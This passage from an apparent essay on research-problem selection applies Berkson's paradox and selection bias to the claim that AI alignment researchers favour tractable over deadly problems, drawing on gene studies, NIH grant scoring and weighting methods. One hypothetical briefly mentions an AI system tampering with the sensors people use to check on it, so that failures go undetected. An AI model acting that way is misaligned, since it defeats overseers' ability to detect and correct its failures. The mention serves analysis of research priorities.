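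They also tried it on real data from the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, which recruited pregnant women in the UK in the early 1990s. A mother's education shouldn't predict whether she has a boy or a girl, and in the full sample it didn't. Among families who returned a questionnaire when the child was 20, more educated mothers seemed more likely to have had sons. The regression coefficient moved by 0.134, and the estimated interaction between education and the child's sex in the response rates was 0.133. Mothers' depression status and the child's sex also both predicted who responded, but there was no clear interaction between them, and the coefficient for depression moved by only 0.034. Two traits can both influence selection quite strongly without selection changing the association between them much.

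### A bar on the sum

Now suppose researchers add the two scores and study the problems whose totals clear some bar. Under this compensating rule, a very lethal problem can be selected despite poor feedback, and a very tractable one can be selected without being especially lethal. The minimum lethality a problem needs is the bar minus its tractability, so among studied problems, tractability does carry information about lethality.

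Personnel psychologists have the same difficulty when employers hire on a combined score. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) warn in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* that the correlation between two hiring criteria among the people hired can be very different from the correlation among all applicants. An applicant who scores low on one criterion needs a very high score on the other to reach a high total.

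For independent normal traits, the correlation among studied problems is the one already calculated for ease and lethality, with the sign reversed because lethality now counts in a problem's favour. It is -(1 - k) ÷ (1 + k), where k is again the share of variance that selection leaves. If the traits already have a correlation r in the population, it becomes

[(1 + r) × k - (1 - r)] ÷ [(1 + r) × k + (1 - r)].

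| Share studied | Correlation if r = -0.5 | Correlation if r = 0 | Correlation if r = +0.25 | Mean lethality if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | -0.78 | -0.47 | -0.25 | +0.56 |
| 10% | -0.89 | -0.71 | -0.56 | +1.24 |
| 1% | -0.94 | -0.82 | -0.72 | +1.88 |

Under the sum rule, raising the bar makes the correlation more negative, whereas choosing for tractability alone weakens an existing correlation as the bar rises. The sum rule can even reverse a positive correlation. If only the top 10% of problems are studied, the correlation among them is positive only if the population correlation is above +0.71. A negative correlation among problems chosen this way is therefore compatible with almost any relation in the population, including one where tractable problems are clearly more lethal.

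All of this assumes that researchers weigh the traits equally and judge them accurately. If lethality counted only a tenth as much as tractability, the correlation in the top 10% would be -0.20. Errors of judgment also weaken the correlation. *Collider stratification bias II*, an epidemiological paper, similarly predicts less bias when two variables don't affect the selected variable directly. Researchers act on their impressions of a problem, so its actual traits affect their choice only indirectly. If the error in each impression varied as much as the trait itself, the correlation in the top 10% would shrink from -0.71 to -0.26. Mean lethality would fall less sharply, from 1.24 to 0.88 standard deviations above the population mean.

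### McElreath's grant proposals

The published model closest to the alignment case is about science funding. In *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, a chapter of his textbook *Statistical Rethinking*, McElreath (2020) considers the common impression that the most newsworthy studies are the least trustworthy. He argues that this correlation can arise simply because reviewers care about both newsworthiness and trustworthiness, even if popular topics don't attract worse researchers.

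His simulation creates 200 grant proposals with independent, normally distributed scores for the two qualities, adds the scores, and funds the top 10%. In the run printed in an online reworking of the chapter, the correlation among the 20 funded proposals is -0.77. For a very large population, the correlation would be -0.71, as in the table. With only 20 proposals, it could easily fall anywhere from about -0.4 to -0.9 by chance.

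In code posted three years before the book, McElreath (2017) simulated 500 papers whose rigour and innovation had a correlation of +0.25, and again kept the top tenth by total score. This is the case in the table where +0.25 becomes -0.56, so the more rigorous published papers tend to be less innovative, even though the opposite is true among all papers.

McElreath writes that the correlation requires only that reviewers care about both qualities, but his code also has them add the scores. Reviewers who demanded a minimum of each quality would care about both and create no correlation. To show that Berkson's paradox explains the pattern critics see in alignment, we would therefore need evidence that researchers let a strength in tractability or lethality make up for a weakness in the other, as well as evidence that they care about both.

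### What a compensating rule does to average lethality

Anyone who explains the critics' pattern by a compensating rule must also accept that studied problems tend to be more lethal than others. Under the top-10% sum rule with independent traits, the average studied problem is 1.24 standard deviations more lethal than the population average, and more lethal than about 89% of all problems. Researchers study nearly half of the most lethal tenth of problems, but only a tenth of problems overall. About one in twenty studied problems is less lethal than average, compared with half of all problems.

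This lethality isn't confined to the slow problems. The bar for the top 10% is a total of 1.81, so a problem of average tractability must be at least 1.81 standard deviations more lethal than average to get in. A problem two standard deviations more tractable than average can get in with a lethality of -0.19. Averaging over everything above the relevant minimum gives:

| Tractability of studied problem | Minimum lethality | Mean lethality |
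|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.4 |
| 2 | -0.19 | 0.7 |
| 3 | -1.19 | 0.2 |

Among studied problems, mean lethality falls towards zero as tractability rises, but never below it, because cutting off the bottom of a distribution can't lower its mean. The most tractable studied problems look harmless beside the others because the others are extraordinarily lethal. On average, they are still at least as lethal as problems in general.

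In the alignment version, the mean lethality of the studied problems does not fall below average at any tractability score, though single problems can. At a tractability of 3, about 43% of the studied problems are less lethal than average. McElreath's chapter notes that the most newsworthy funded studies may have "less than average trustworthiness", which is likewise right for single studies but not for the mean at any given score. A straight line through the studied problems is a misleading guide to the mean, because it crosses zero at a tractability of about 3 and keeps going down. At a tractability of 4 it gives a lethality of -0.7, whereas the true mean is slightly above zero.

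These results do not depend on normal distributions or on selection on a sum. By Bayes' theorem, the distribution of lethality among studied problems of a given tractability is the population distribution for that tractability, reweighted by each problem's chance of study. If a more lethal problem is always at least as likely to be studied as a less lethal one of the same tractability, then studied problems are at least as lethal, on average, as all problems of that tractability. Four of the rules in the first table meet this condition. Even under "at least one trait", where the correlation is -0.50, half of the studied tractable problems are lethal, the same share as in the population.

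If tractable problems really are less lethal, the selection rule has an even larger effect on the average lethality of the chosen problems. With a population correlation of -0.5, choosing the top 10% for tractability alone puts mean lethality 0.88 standard deviations below the population's, while choosing the top 10% on the sum of tractability and lethality puts it 0.88 above. The correlation would be negative in both fields, at -0.23 under the first rule and -0.89 under the second, and the field with the much stronger correlation would be working on much more lethal problems.

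A field can choose lethal problems without creating a negative correlation between tractability and lethality. Setting a separate bar for each score, with each bar admitting the top 32%, would also select a tenth of all problems. Their mean lethality would be 1.13 standard deviations above average, and the two scores would be uncorrelated. Selecting by the sum of the scores instead raises mean lethality by only another 0.11 standard deviations.

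### Negative correlations without the extra lethality

Selection can also create a negative correlation in a field that does neglect lethal problems. This requires lethality to put researchers off in at least some cases. Suppose companies mostly fix tractable problems that annoy their customers, and avoid tractable lethal ones because the tests are risky. A smaller group of theorists looks for lethal problems and doesn't mind slow feedback. The overall chance that a problem is studied might then be 0.4 for problems that are both tractable and lethal, 0.8 for those that are only tractable, 0.3 for those that are only lethal, and 0.1 for those that are neither.

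Of the 400 problems, this field studies 40 that are both tractable and lethal, 80 that are only tractable, 30 that are only lethal and 10 that are neither. The interaction ratio is one sixth, a stronger negative association than under the additive rule. Only 44% of the studied problems are lethal, a smaller share than in the population, and among the studied tractable problems the share is a third. The correlation is still an artefact of selection, since the traits are independent in the population, but here the critics would be right that researchers had passed over lethal problems.

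Nguyen and colleagues call this a qualitative interaction, meaning that the direction of one trait's effect on selection depends on the other trait. They prove that when selection works this way, the association between the two traits always has opposite signs among selected and unselected cases. Here, lethality halves the chance that a tractable problem is studied and triples the chance that an intractable one is, and the odds ratio among the 240 unstudied problems is about 3.9.

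Lethality's effect doesn't have to change direction between tractable and intractable problems. If lethality reduced the chance of a problem being chosen from 0.9 to 0.3 for tractable problems, and from 0.2 to 0.15 for intractable ones, the interaction ratio would be 0.44. Lethality would deter researchers from both kinds of problem, but proportionally more from tractable ones, where feedback is good. A defender of the field who attributes the negative correlation to selection therefore still has to show that lethality attracts researchers to tractable problems rather than driving them away.

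## How researchers and funders choose problems in practice

Selection can explain the pattern that critics see in alignment research only if researchers let high tractability make up for low lethality, and vice versa. Nobody can look up whether they do, because there is no list of the problems that alignment researchers considered and dropped. Some other fields have such records. Geneticists have a catalogue of human genes that includes those nobody has studied, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, keeps the scores of both rejected and successful applications.

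### Why some human genes get studied

A few human genes have thousands of papers each, while more than a quarter of human genes have never been the main subject of one. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) asked in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* whether the genes' own properties could explain this. They collected 430 chemical, physical and biological features for each of 12,948 genes and trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes to predict the number of papers on the rest. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.64. With only 15 of the features, it was 0.61. These 15 include how much RNA and protein a gene produces, how long it is, and whether its protein repels water. Scientists had suspected all of them of affecting how easy a gene was to study with traditional methods.

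This may not be selection for tractability alone, because four of the fifteen features measure how poorly mutations in the gene are tolerated, which is also a sign of importance. Importance seems to have some influence. The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely as the least-studied to be sensitive to mutations that disable them, or to have turned up in genome-wide searches for genes linked to diseases and other traits, but they received 13 times as much attention on average.

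Funding followed a similar pattern. A model that used the genes' features and the dates of the first papers on related animal genes predicted NIH spending per gene with a rank correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and a model that used only those links reached 0.43.

Some genes suggest that importance can make up for difficulty. The RNA of TERT, a gene for part of the enzyme telomerase, is undetectable in most adult tissues, and genes like that usually have few papers. Researchers study TERT heavily anyway because its absence keeps cells from multiplying too much. But C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis and showed up often in experiments, and until recently nobody had followed it up. To show that importance generally compensates for difficulty, we would need to know how likely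 a gene is to be studied under each of the four combinations of ease and importance, which the paper doesn't report. Its results are closest to a rule based on ease alone, with importance as a weaker influence.

Researchers may also judge how easy a problem is by outdated standards. Genes that scientists had reported by 1991 were 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on related genes in other organisms to their model, its rank correlation with the number of papers on human genes rose to 0.87. Yet data that could help someone plan experiments already existed for 83% of the genes without a full paper. Researchers seem to have inherited choices that made sense with older methods. An alignment researcher who likewise stays with problems that were easy to test on earlier models is still choosing by tractability,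 but using an outdated measure of it. As long as the outdated part of that measure is unrelated to lethality, it adds noise but no correlation.

In a follow-up, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) tried to find the stage at which researchers drop unfamiliar genes. They looked at 909 genome-wide studies. The 148 that measured gene activity found 18,295 genes whose activity changed in at least one experiment, but their titles and abstracts named only 161 of these. Those 161 were much better studied than the full 18,295, which were about as well studied as human genes in general. The experiments therefore found neglected genes, but the researchers left them out of their titles and abstracts.

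Richardson and colleagues also tested 45 proposed reasons for favouring a gene and found that 33 were associated with being named in at least one type of study. Among the reasons measured on a continuous scale, the number of existing papers was the most informative. Since 2001, papers on less popular genes have tended to receive more citations, so fear of being ignored was not a good reason to avoid neglected genes. However, the genome-wide studies themselves did not receive noticeably more citations when they highlighted these genes.

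The paper also complicates the evidence that importance attracts researchers. Genome-wide searches have found many more links to traits for longer genes, and length is one of the fifteen features that predict how much attention a gene gets from researchers. Some genes may therefore seem important partly because the available methods detect them easily. Ratings of alignment problems could have the same fault if people consider a danger serious only after an experiment has demonstrated it.

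Urgency doesn't appear to change these habits much. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that researchers kept ignoring genes flagged by genome-wide COVID-19 data unless those genes had already been studied more than others. The paper could not yet determine how important each gene was, and it noted that later research might fill the gap. For Alzheimer's disease, Richardson and colleagues report that 44% of the genes that an NIH initiative identified as promising targets had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease.

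### How NIH reviewers combine importance and feasibility

Grant review is closer to the choice between alignment problems because reviewers score importance and feasibility separately. Between 2010 and 2024, NIH reviewers gave each application for a standard research grant five scores from 1 (best) to 9. These included "Significance", the importance of the problem, and "Approach", how sound and workable the plan was. Approach is the closest measure of tractability in these data, though it is not the same as fast feedback.

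Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, examined 123,707 applications from 2010 to 2013, of which NIH funded 17%. Other scores being equal, each one-point improvement multiplied the odds of funding by 6.2 for Approach and by 2.1 for Significance. By these figures, an application that was one point worse on Approach would need to be about two and a half points better on Significance to have the same odds of funding.

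Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *NIH peer review*, found nearly the same trade-off in later data. Their study of racial disparities in funding modeled 7,471 reviews from 2014 to 2016, and also estimated how the separate scores related to each reviewer's preliminary overall score. A one-point change in Approach went with a change of 0.60 in the overall score, compared with 0.26 for Significance and 0.13 for Innovation. A 2.3-point improvement in Significance would therefore offset a one-point worsening in Approach. Reviewers arrived at this trade-off without a formula, since NIH told them to weigh the criteria as they saw fit.

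Eblen and colleagues also found a positive interaction, so applications that were good on both Approach and Significance did better than the separate effects predicted. In a logistic model with a positive interaction, selection can shift the association between the two scores among funded applications in either direction, depending on the baseline chance of funding, so it doesn't necessarily create a negative correlation. The table applies their rounded estimates to a hypothetical baseline application and to versions that improve on one score or both.

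| Baseline odds | Improvement | Neither | Significance only | Approach only | Both | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 point | 9% | 17% | 38% | 61% | 0.83 |
| 0.03 | 1 point | 3% | 6% | 16% | 32% | 1.00 |
| 0.03 | 2 points | 3% | 12% | 54% | 91% | 0.43 |

When funding is unlikely, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so multiplying the odds by one factor for each score nearly multiplies the probability by the same factors. Selection that multiplies the probability this way creates no correlation between the scores. The approximation fails as the probability approaches 1, because a probability can't exceed 1. In the last row, an application that is two points better on Approach already has an even chance, so better Significance can't quadruple its chance as it does for the baseline application. Compensation matters most when strength in one trait is nearly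 enough by itself to get a project funded.

Among all applications, the correlation between Approach and Significance was 0.72. If NIH had funded the top 17% by a weighted sum of these two scores, the correlation among funded applications would have been about 0.2. This estimate uses the weights from Erosheva and colleagues and assumes that the scores were jointly normal. The actual correlation is probably higher because other considerations also affected funding. Even funding strictly by the weighted sum would not have made important projects look less feasible than unimportant ones.

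That 0.72 may overstate how often important problems are feasible. The same people scored both, and a reviewer who liked an application may have raised all its scores. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award*, which covers early-career grants, also found positive correlations between all the separate scores. Erosheva and colleagues warn that their model doesn't assume that reviewers score the criteria first and derive the overall score from them. A reviewer might form her opinion of an application first and then choose scores to match, in which case the weights would describe how she justifies her choice rather than how she makes it. The applications are also a selected group, since scientists seldom spend months writing a proposal for a problem they have no idea how to approach.

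NIH has since changed the scoring. Its 2023 notice announcing the change says that reviewers should ask whether a project should be done and whether it can be done. For applications due since January 2025, reviewers using NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* answer these questions with one score from 1 to 9 for importance and another for rigour and feasibility, rather than a yes or no to each. The framework adds that an application "does not need to be strong in all categories". Where feasibility is uncertain, reviewers are told to consider whether the potential for major advances balances the uncertainty, which explicitly lets importance make up for low tractability. Expertise and resources are closer to a separate requirement, since reviewers now judge them only as sufficient or not, though they still consider any gaps in the overall score.

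Some NIH institutes used to publish a payline, a cut-off on applications' percentile scores. Adams, Aklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* that NIH no longer allows paylines and that directors weigh the agency's mission, the balance of the programme, career stage, geography and available funds as well as the overall score. In August, NIH (2026) confirmed that its institutes had stopped using paylines. Where these considerations are unrelated to importance and feasibility, they act as noise and weaken any correlation between the two that a cut-off would create.

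A funded project must also get past journal referees, who may want something different from what grant reviewers want. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) models this with scientists who value experiments for changing beliefs. In its example, an experiment could settle whether there is life on Mars. Seventy percent of the field is almost certain that there isn't, and the other 30% is almost certain that there is. If grant reviewers care only about what they expect to learn, they value the experiment at zero, because each of them expects to be proved right. If they care about changing their colleagues' minds, they value it at 0.42 on average, on a scale where 1 means that everyone changes their mind. A scientist thinking about publication values it at 0.3 if she expects to find no life and 0.7 if she expects to find some.

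Most projects need to pass both grant review and publication review. These reviews would set separate thresholds for tractability and lethality if the grant panel judged one and the referees independently judged the other, but Gross and Bergstrom don't describe such a division. In their model, both reviews concern the value of changing beliefs. Their argument is also theoretical, so it doesn't show how funders and journals treat feasibility in practice.

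### Alon's advice on feasibility and interest

In his 2009 essay *How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Uri Alon suggests that young scientists plot possible projects on a graph of feasibility against interest. If one project is both easier and more interesting than another, the scientist can drop the second. The remaining projects form what economists call a Pareto front. Which of these to choose depends on the scientist's situation, and Alon advises beginners to pick one of the easier projects.

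Alon's rule is compensating, and it makes the rank correlation between feasibility and interest exactly -1 among projects on the Pareto front, whatever it was among all projects. Of any two projects on the front, the easier one must be less interesting, or the rule would have eliminated the other. With 400 projects and two independent traits, about six or seven would be on the front on average.

If everyone in a field followed Alon's advice perfectly, the field would look much as critics say alignment does, with the quickest problems being the least important. Real scientists compare only the few projects they know about and judge them imprecisely, so the negative correlation between quickness and importance would be weaker. Alon's essay also recommends a way to choose problems rather than describing how scientists choose them, and the gene studies suggest that many choose what others have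 already studied instead.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, has a more formal method. It compares problems by their *importance* (or scale), *tractability* and *neglectedness*. One version defines these so that multiplying them gives the good done by an extra dollar:

The good done per extra dollar equals the good done per share of the problem solved, multiplied by the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources, multiplied by the proportional increase in resources per extra dollar.

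The three factors are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness, and their middle terms cancel when multiplied. An extra dollar is a larger proportional increase in funding for a problem that receives little money, so such problems score higher on neglectedness. Tractability here means how much of a problem a given increase in resources would solve, which is related to the speed of feedback but distinct from it. For alignment, importance roughly corresponds to lethality.

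Whether selection creates a correlation depends on how a funder uses the product. Suppose, ignoring neglectedness for now, that each of the 400 problems in the earlier examples scores 3 on a trait it has and 1 on a trait it lacks. The product is 9 for a problem with both traits, 3 for a problem with one and 1 for a problem with neither. A funder who backs each problem with a probability of one tenth of its product is following the multiplicative rule, so the traits stay independent, as they would with any other scores.

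Another funder uses the same scores but backs every problem whose product is at least 3. She is following the "at least one trait" rule, so the correlation among the funded problems is -0.50. Since

log(tractability × lethality) = log(tractability) + log(lethality),

a cut-off on the product is a bar on the sum of the logarithms. With independent, normally distributed logarithms, admitting the top 10% again gives a correlation of -0.71.

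A funder who ranks problems by the product of their scores and funds them in order until the money runs out is using a cut-off. When people use the framework to rank problems, as intended, a high score on one factor can therefore make up for a low score on another. A field with many funders, each with different estimates, would fall somewhere between a strict cut-off and the proportional rule.

Neglectedness weakens the effect if it is independent of the other two traits. If the logarithms of all three traits are independent and normally distributed, and only the top 10% of problems are chosen, the correlation between tractability and lethality among the chosen problems is -0.38. The proportional rule still creates no correlation, because neglectedness averages out.

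But neglectedness depends on what people have funded before. Suppose past spending on each problem was proportional to the sum of its tractability and lethality scores, or 6, 4, 4 and 2 for the four kinds of problem. A new funder divides the product of each problem's scores by past spending on it, and makes grants with probability proportional to the result. Her relative rates are 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The interaction ratio among her grants is 1.33, a positive association. Allowing for neglect can therefore have the opposite effect on new grants from a compensating rule.

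### Wentworth's charge

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, claims that most people in AI safety work on easy problems when they should work on plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. He takes this as given, linking to other posts that argue for it, and tries to explain how it happened. His evidence is his experience of the field and a few invented characters.

Two hypothetical researchers, Alice and Bob, are new to alignment. Alice tries eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people see is misleading. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see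 that he has results, but it is hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive. If this happens across the field, most researchers end up working on easy problems.

Taken literally, this model describes selection for ease alone, which creates no correlation between ease and importance and need not steer a field away from bottlenecks. Wentworth partly concedes this when he notes that, under the model, the easy problems may be the right ones to work on. His conclusion also requires bottleneck problems to be harder than most.

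The story of Alice and Bob also leaves out how they first chose their problems. Suppose that newcomers try half of the lethal problems and a quarter of the others, regardless of tractability, and then stay with 80% of the tractable ones and 10% of the rest, regardless of lethality. The chance that a problem is studied is then the product of the two rates, as it is when a problem must clear a separate bar for each trait, so tractability and lethality stay independent among the studied problems. Two thirds of the studied problems are lethal, compared with half of all problems.

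Selection could explain a negative correlation here only if researchers like Alice kept working on lethal problems despite making little progress. If researchers stuck with 40% of the problems that were lethal but intractable, because the stakes seemed to justify years without results, the interaction ratio would fall from 1 to 0.25. Wentworth thinks that people in Alice's position usually leave, burn out or lose their funding. If he's right, researchers don't let lethality make up for lack of progress, and Berkson's paradox is a poor explanation of the pattern he describes. To use the paradox against him, a defender of the field would first have to dispute his account of how people behave.

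He describes two other mechanisms that would have different effects. In one, the head of an AI company needs a safety strategy and hears from two experts. One thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing to build more capable systems, while the other's views can be read as permitting the race. The company adopts the second expert's view. It therefore selects against problems that seem too dangerous to fit its plans, so lethality would deter researchers, at least inside companies. This could lower the average lethality of the field's problems, regardless of its effect on the correlation.

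In the other, a researcher called Carol realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Tampering can make failures undetectable, which removes the feedback she would need to learn from her mistakes. She can't see where to begin, so she turns to an easier problem and justifies the choice afterwards. Here the danger reduces the feedback, as in the earlier model, where feedback equals ease minus lethality. Tractable problems would then be less lethal even without selection.

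Wentworth also thinks tractability depends on who is trying. He thinks physicists often see ways to approach the hard problems when typical recruits see none, and he recommends recruiting people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc and keeping them mostly separate from the existing field. In the comments on the post, he explained that he meant the range of mathematical tools physicists know, more than raw intelligence. If he is right, recruiting different people would change which problems are tractable, so a field could keep choosing problems by tractability alone and still end up with different ones.

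### The replies

Several replies accepted that researchers favour easy problems but denied that this made the work useless. One commenter suggested that easy alignment work might turn out to matter, as early work on large language models had. Many researchers dismissed neural networks as learning only the surface of language. Work on scaling them up, including papers that later seemed among the most important, was unpopular or went almost unnoticed. At the time, nobody could be sure whether such models were a first step towards general intelligence or a curiosity.

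The comparison gives reason to distrust confident judgments about which problems are bottlenecks. If experts misjudged the importance of scaling so badly, a critic's ratings of lethality or relevance could be equally wrong, and so could the correlation he believes he sees. But the example doesn't show that fields tend to choose well, since by the commenter's account the most popular work in those years was often not what succeeded. Wentworth replied that he didn't dispute that most work in any field is bad. He objected that in alignment the bad work also attracts the most people. He proposed asking whether a piece of work would still be relevant after the rest of the problem had been solved and many other things had changed.

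The same commenter suggested that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, might pass this test. Wentworth largely agreed. He thought most interpretability research was poor, but that the pressures on what became popular in the field were not too bad. Given about ten times as much time as he expected to have, he thought the field might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. Interpretability offers plenty of quick experiments, so even on Wentworth's view, a tractable area can also be relevant to the deadly problems. He and the commenter differed more over whether it would produce results soon enough.

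In another reply, a commenter objected that Alice may have given up too soon, since nobody has proved that eliciting latent knowledge or debate can't work. The commenter cited published experiments on both and argued that these papers wouldn't exist if the researchers had accepted the theoretical objections. On this view, researchers often learn how tractable a problem is by working on it, and Alice's departure is itself an example of flinching away from a hard problem. A field that chooses problems by how tractable they first appear would then neglect some that are easier than they look.

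Another objection was that feedback is part of what makes research worth doing. People who reason abstractly for a long time without checking their ideas against reality tend to get confused, so years of work on a deadly problem with no feedback may produce elegant but useless mathematics. The objection supports choosing problems for their tractability, but it doesn't dispute Wentworth's description of how people choose them.

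The discussion also contained some anecdotal evidence that lethality can put people off. One commenter recalled that when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation that worked on the theoretical foundations of intelligent agents, essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. The institute's extreme pessimism also discouraged them, since there seemed to be little point in trying if it was right. That would reduce the number of people working on the problems that looked both deadliest and hardest, and a compensating rule needs those problems in the sample.

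Others pointed out that good early work may have no results to show for years, which makes it hard to decide whom to fund and to persuade anyone else to pay. A funder could still support such work because the problem is deadly enough to justify the risk. How well this kind of compensation explains the pattern critics described depends on how often funders make that choice, and the discussion gave no figures.

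## Testing a list of studied problems for selection effects

A list of rated problems could supply some of the missing figures. Suppose a critic has marked 30 studied alignment problems as tractable or not, and lethal or not. Eight have both traits, ten are only tractable, nine are only lethal and three have neither. On this invented list, the correlation is -0.30 and the odds ratio is 0.27, so the tractable problems are less often lethal than the others. To draw conclusions about all alignment problems, the critic would also need to list unstudied ones and have different people rate each trait. The critic would then need to estimate how likely problems with each combination of traits are to be studied, correct for those chances, and report how uncertain the result is.

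### Listing the problems nobody studies

Estimating the chance that a given kind of problem gets studied requires a count of all problems of that kind, but the critic's list contains only the studied ones. Unstudied problems might come from rejected grant proposals, abandoned thesis topics, published lists of open questions, and accounts of possible catastrophes that nobody followed up.

These sources are selective too, because people write down the problems they think are worth recording, and those are seldom both slow and harmless. Take the 400 problems under the additive rule again, where researchers study only 10 of the 100 slow, harmless problems. Suppose the critic finds only 20 of the 90 unstudied problems of that kind, but every other unstudied problem. He would then estimate the chance that a slow, harmless problem is studied as 10 in 30 instead of 10 in 100, and the interaction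 ratio as 1.2 instead of 0.36. After correcting for selection with that ratio, he would put the odds ratio among all problems at 0.3, when it is really 1. Leaving out slow, harmless problems therefore makes the critic's case look stronger than it is.

### Separate raters for each trait

If one person rates both traits, a single impression can affect both scores. A critic who thinks of a research area as toy work may rate its problems as both easier and less deadly than they are. If the two traits are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the rater's impression adds an amount with variance 0.5 to the tractability score and subtracts the same amount from the lethality score, the correlation between the scores is -0.5 ÷ 1.5, or -0.33. This is slightly stronger than the correlation on the critic's list, and it involves no selection. An enthusiast who scores her favourite problems highly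 on everything would produce +0.33 instead, as NIH reviewers may have done when they scored both importance and approach.

Having one group rate only tractability and another only lethality removes this effect, as long as the groups don't share the impression. It would also help to hide whether anyone is working on a problem, since a rater who knows that a large team has taken it up may infer that it is tractable. Hiding this from experts may be impossible, but concrete questions should leave less room for impressions. "How many days pass between an attempt and a clear result?" is easier to answer consistently than "How tractable is this?"

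At least two people should rate each trait, so that the critic can see how far they agree. Errors that are unrelated between the two groups of raters weaken the correlation and so obscure a real pattern. If the traits account for 60% of the variance in tractability scores and 50% of the variance in lethality scores, the correlation between the scores is √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55, times the correlation between the traits. A correlation of -0.30 between the scores would then mean a correlation of about -0.55 between the traits. An impression that affects both sets of scores can produce a correlation even when the traits are unrelated.

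### Weighting by the chance of study

*Inverse probability weighting* corrects for selection by counting each studied problem as 1 divided by its chance of study. A problem that had one chance in ten of entering the sample stands for ten problems, itself and nine like it that researchers passed over. Under the additive rule, this gives:

| | Studied | Chance of study | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
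| Tractable and lethal | 90 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 100 |
| Tractable only | 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 100 |
| Lethal only | 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 100 |
| Neither | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

Weighting recovers both the correlation and the average lethality. The odds ratio goes from 0.36 back to 1, and the lethal share goes from 70% back to 50%.

But anyone who had good ratings for all 400 problems could calculate both directly, without weights. Gkatzionis and colleagues acknowledge this about their study of parents and children, where they had the complete sample and didn't have to restrict it. Weighting is useful when some measurement exists only for the selected cases. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, call this a nested sample, a subset with detailed data inside a larger, representative group with basic data. For alignment,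 raters could give every problem a rough yes or no on each trait, which is enough to estimate the four chances. The critic would then weight the careful measurements, such as how long researchers actually waited for results, that would come only from the studied problems.

The ten problems with neither trait each count ten times, so luck in that small group can change the corrected odds ratio a lot. If researchers had taken up seven of them instead of ten, the weighted count would fall to 70 and the corrected odds ratio to 0.7. Even if the critic knew the four chances exactly, the 95% interval for the corrected odds ratio would run from about 0.5 to 2.1.

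### Where weighting fails

Weighting can't recover a kind of problem that nobody studies. Under the "at least one trait" rule, problems with neither trait have no chance of study, so their weighted count would be zero divided by zero, and the odds ratio stays at 0 whatever weights the other problems get. Griffith and colleagues say that every member of the target population must have some chance of selection, and that the observed data alone can't confirm this. Alignment may well violate this condition. If nobody can yet describe certain problems of much more capable systems clearly enough to start on them, no studied problem can represent them. The critic could limit his claim to the kinds of problem that researchers do sometimes study, or get ratings for the others in another way.

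A wrong model of selection can also make the weights wrong. With two yes-or-no traits, the critic can count the share of problems studied in each of the four groups. With finer scores and more traits, he needs a statistical model of selection. Gkatzionis and colleagues report that the usual choice is a logistic regression without interaction terms, often for convenience. Omitting the interaction terms does no harm under the additive rule, where the odds of study in the four groups are 9, 1, 1 and 1/9. Each trait multiplies the odds by nine, so the model fits perfectly.

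Weighting by a logistic model without an interaction term does badly with the field of companies and theorists described earlier. The best-fitting model of this kind estimates the chance of study at 0.54 for problems with both traits (the true chance is 0.4), 0.66 for those that are only tractable (0.8), 0.16 for those that are only lethal (0.3) and 0.24 for those with neither trait (0.1). Weighting by these estimates moves the odds ratio from 0.17 to 0.14, further from the true value of 1. With an interaction term, the model can reproduce all four chances, and the weighted odds ratio is 1.

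A model in which each trait multiplies the chance of study itself, again without an interaction, can't correct the odds ratio in any field. Its interaction ratio is 1 by construction, so dividing by its weights leaves the odds ratio unchanged.

Leaving out interactions can also cause false alarms. Gkatzionis and colleagues fitted logistic models without interactions to data on the families in their study. By the age-20 questionnaire, 22% of sons and 36% of daughters were still taking part, and all six of the mothers' traits the study examined also predicted who responded. A researcher with only these results might expect selection to have distorted all six traits' associations with the child's sex, but only the associations for education and smoking showed clear signs of distortion. For smoking, the coefficient changed by -0.203, and the estimated interaction was -0.238. The paper recommends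 adding interactions to weighting models, but it doesn't test whether this improves the weights.

### When nobody knows the chances

For alignment, the four chances of study will usually be guesses. Jiang and Ding describe a sensitivity analysis that needs only a range for the interaction ratio, and they credit it to the epidemiologist Sander Greenland. The analyst divides the observed odds ratio, and both ends of its confidence interval, by each value in the range.

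For the odds ratio of 1.42 between antibiotics in pregnancy and sudden infant death, an interaction ratio of 0.8 would imply a population odds ratio of 1.78, and one of 1.2 would imply 1.18. Selection would explain the whole association only if the interaction ratio were 1.42, meaning that families with both the antibiotics and the death were overrepresented by that factor beyond what each would produce separately.

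The same division can be applied to the critic's 30 problems, using the selection rules from earlier examples.

| Selection rule | Interaction ratio | Corrected odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and theorists | 0.17 | 1.6 | 0.3 to 8 |
| Additive | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.15 to 3.7 |
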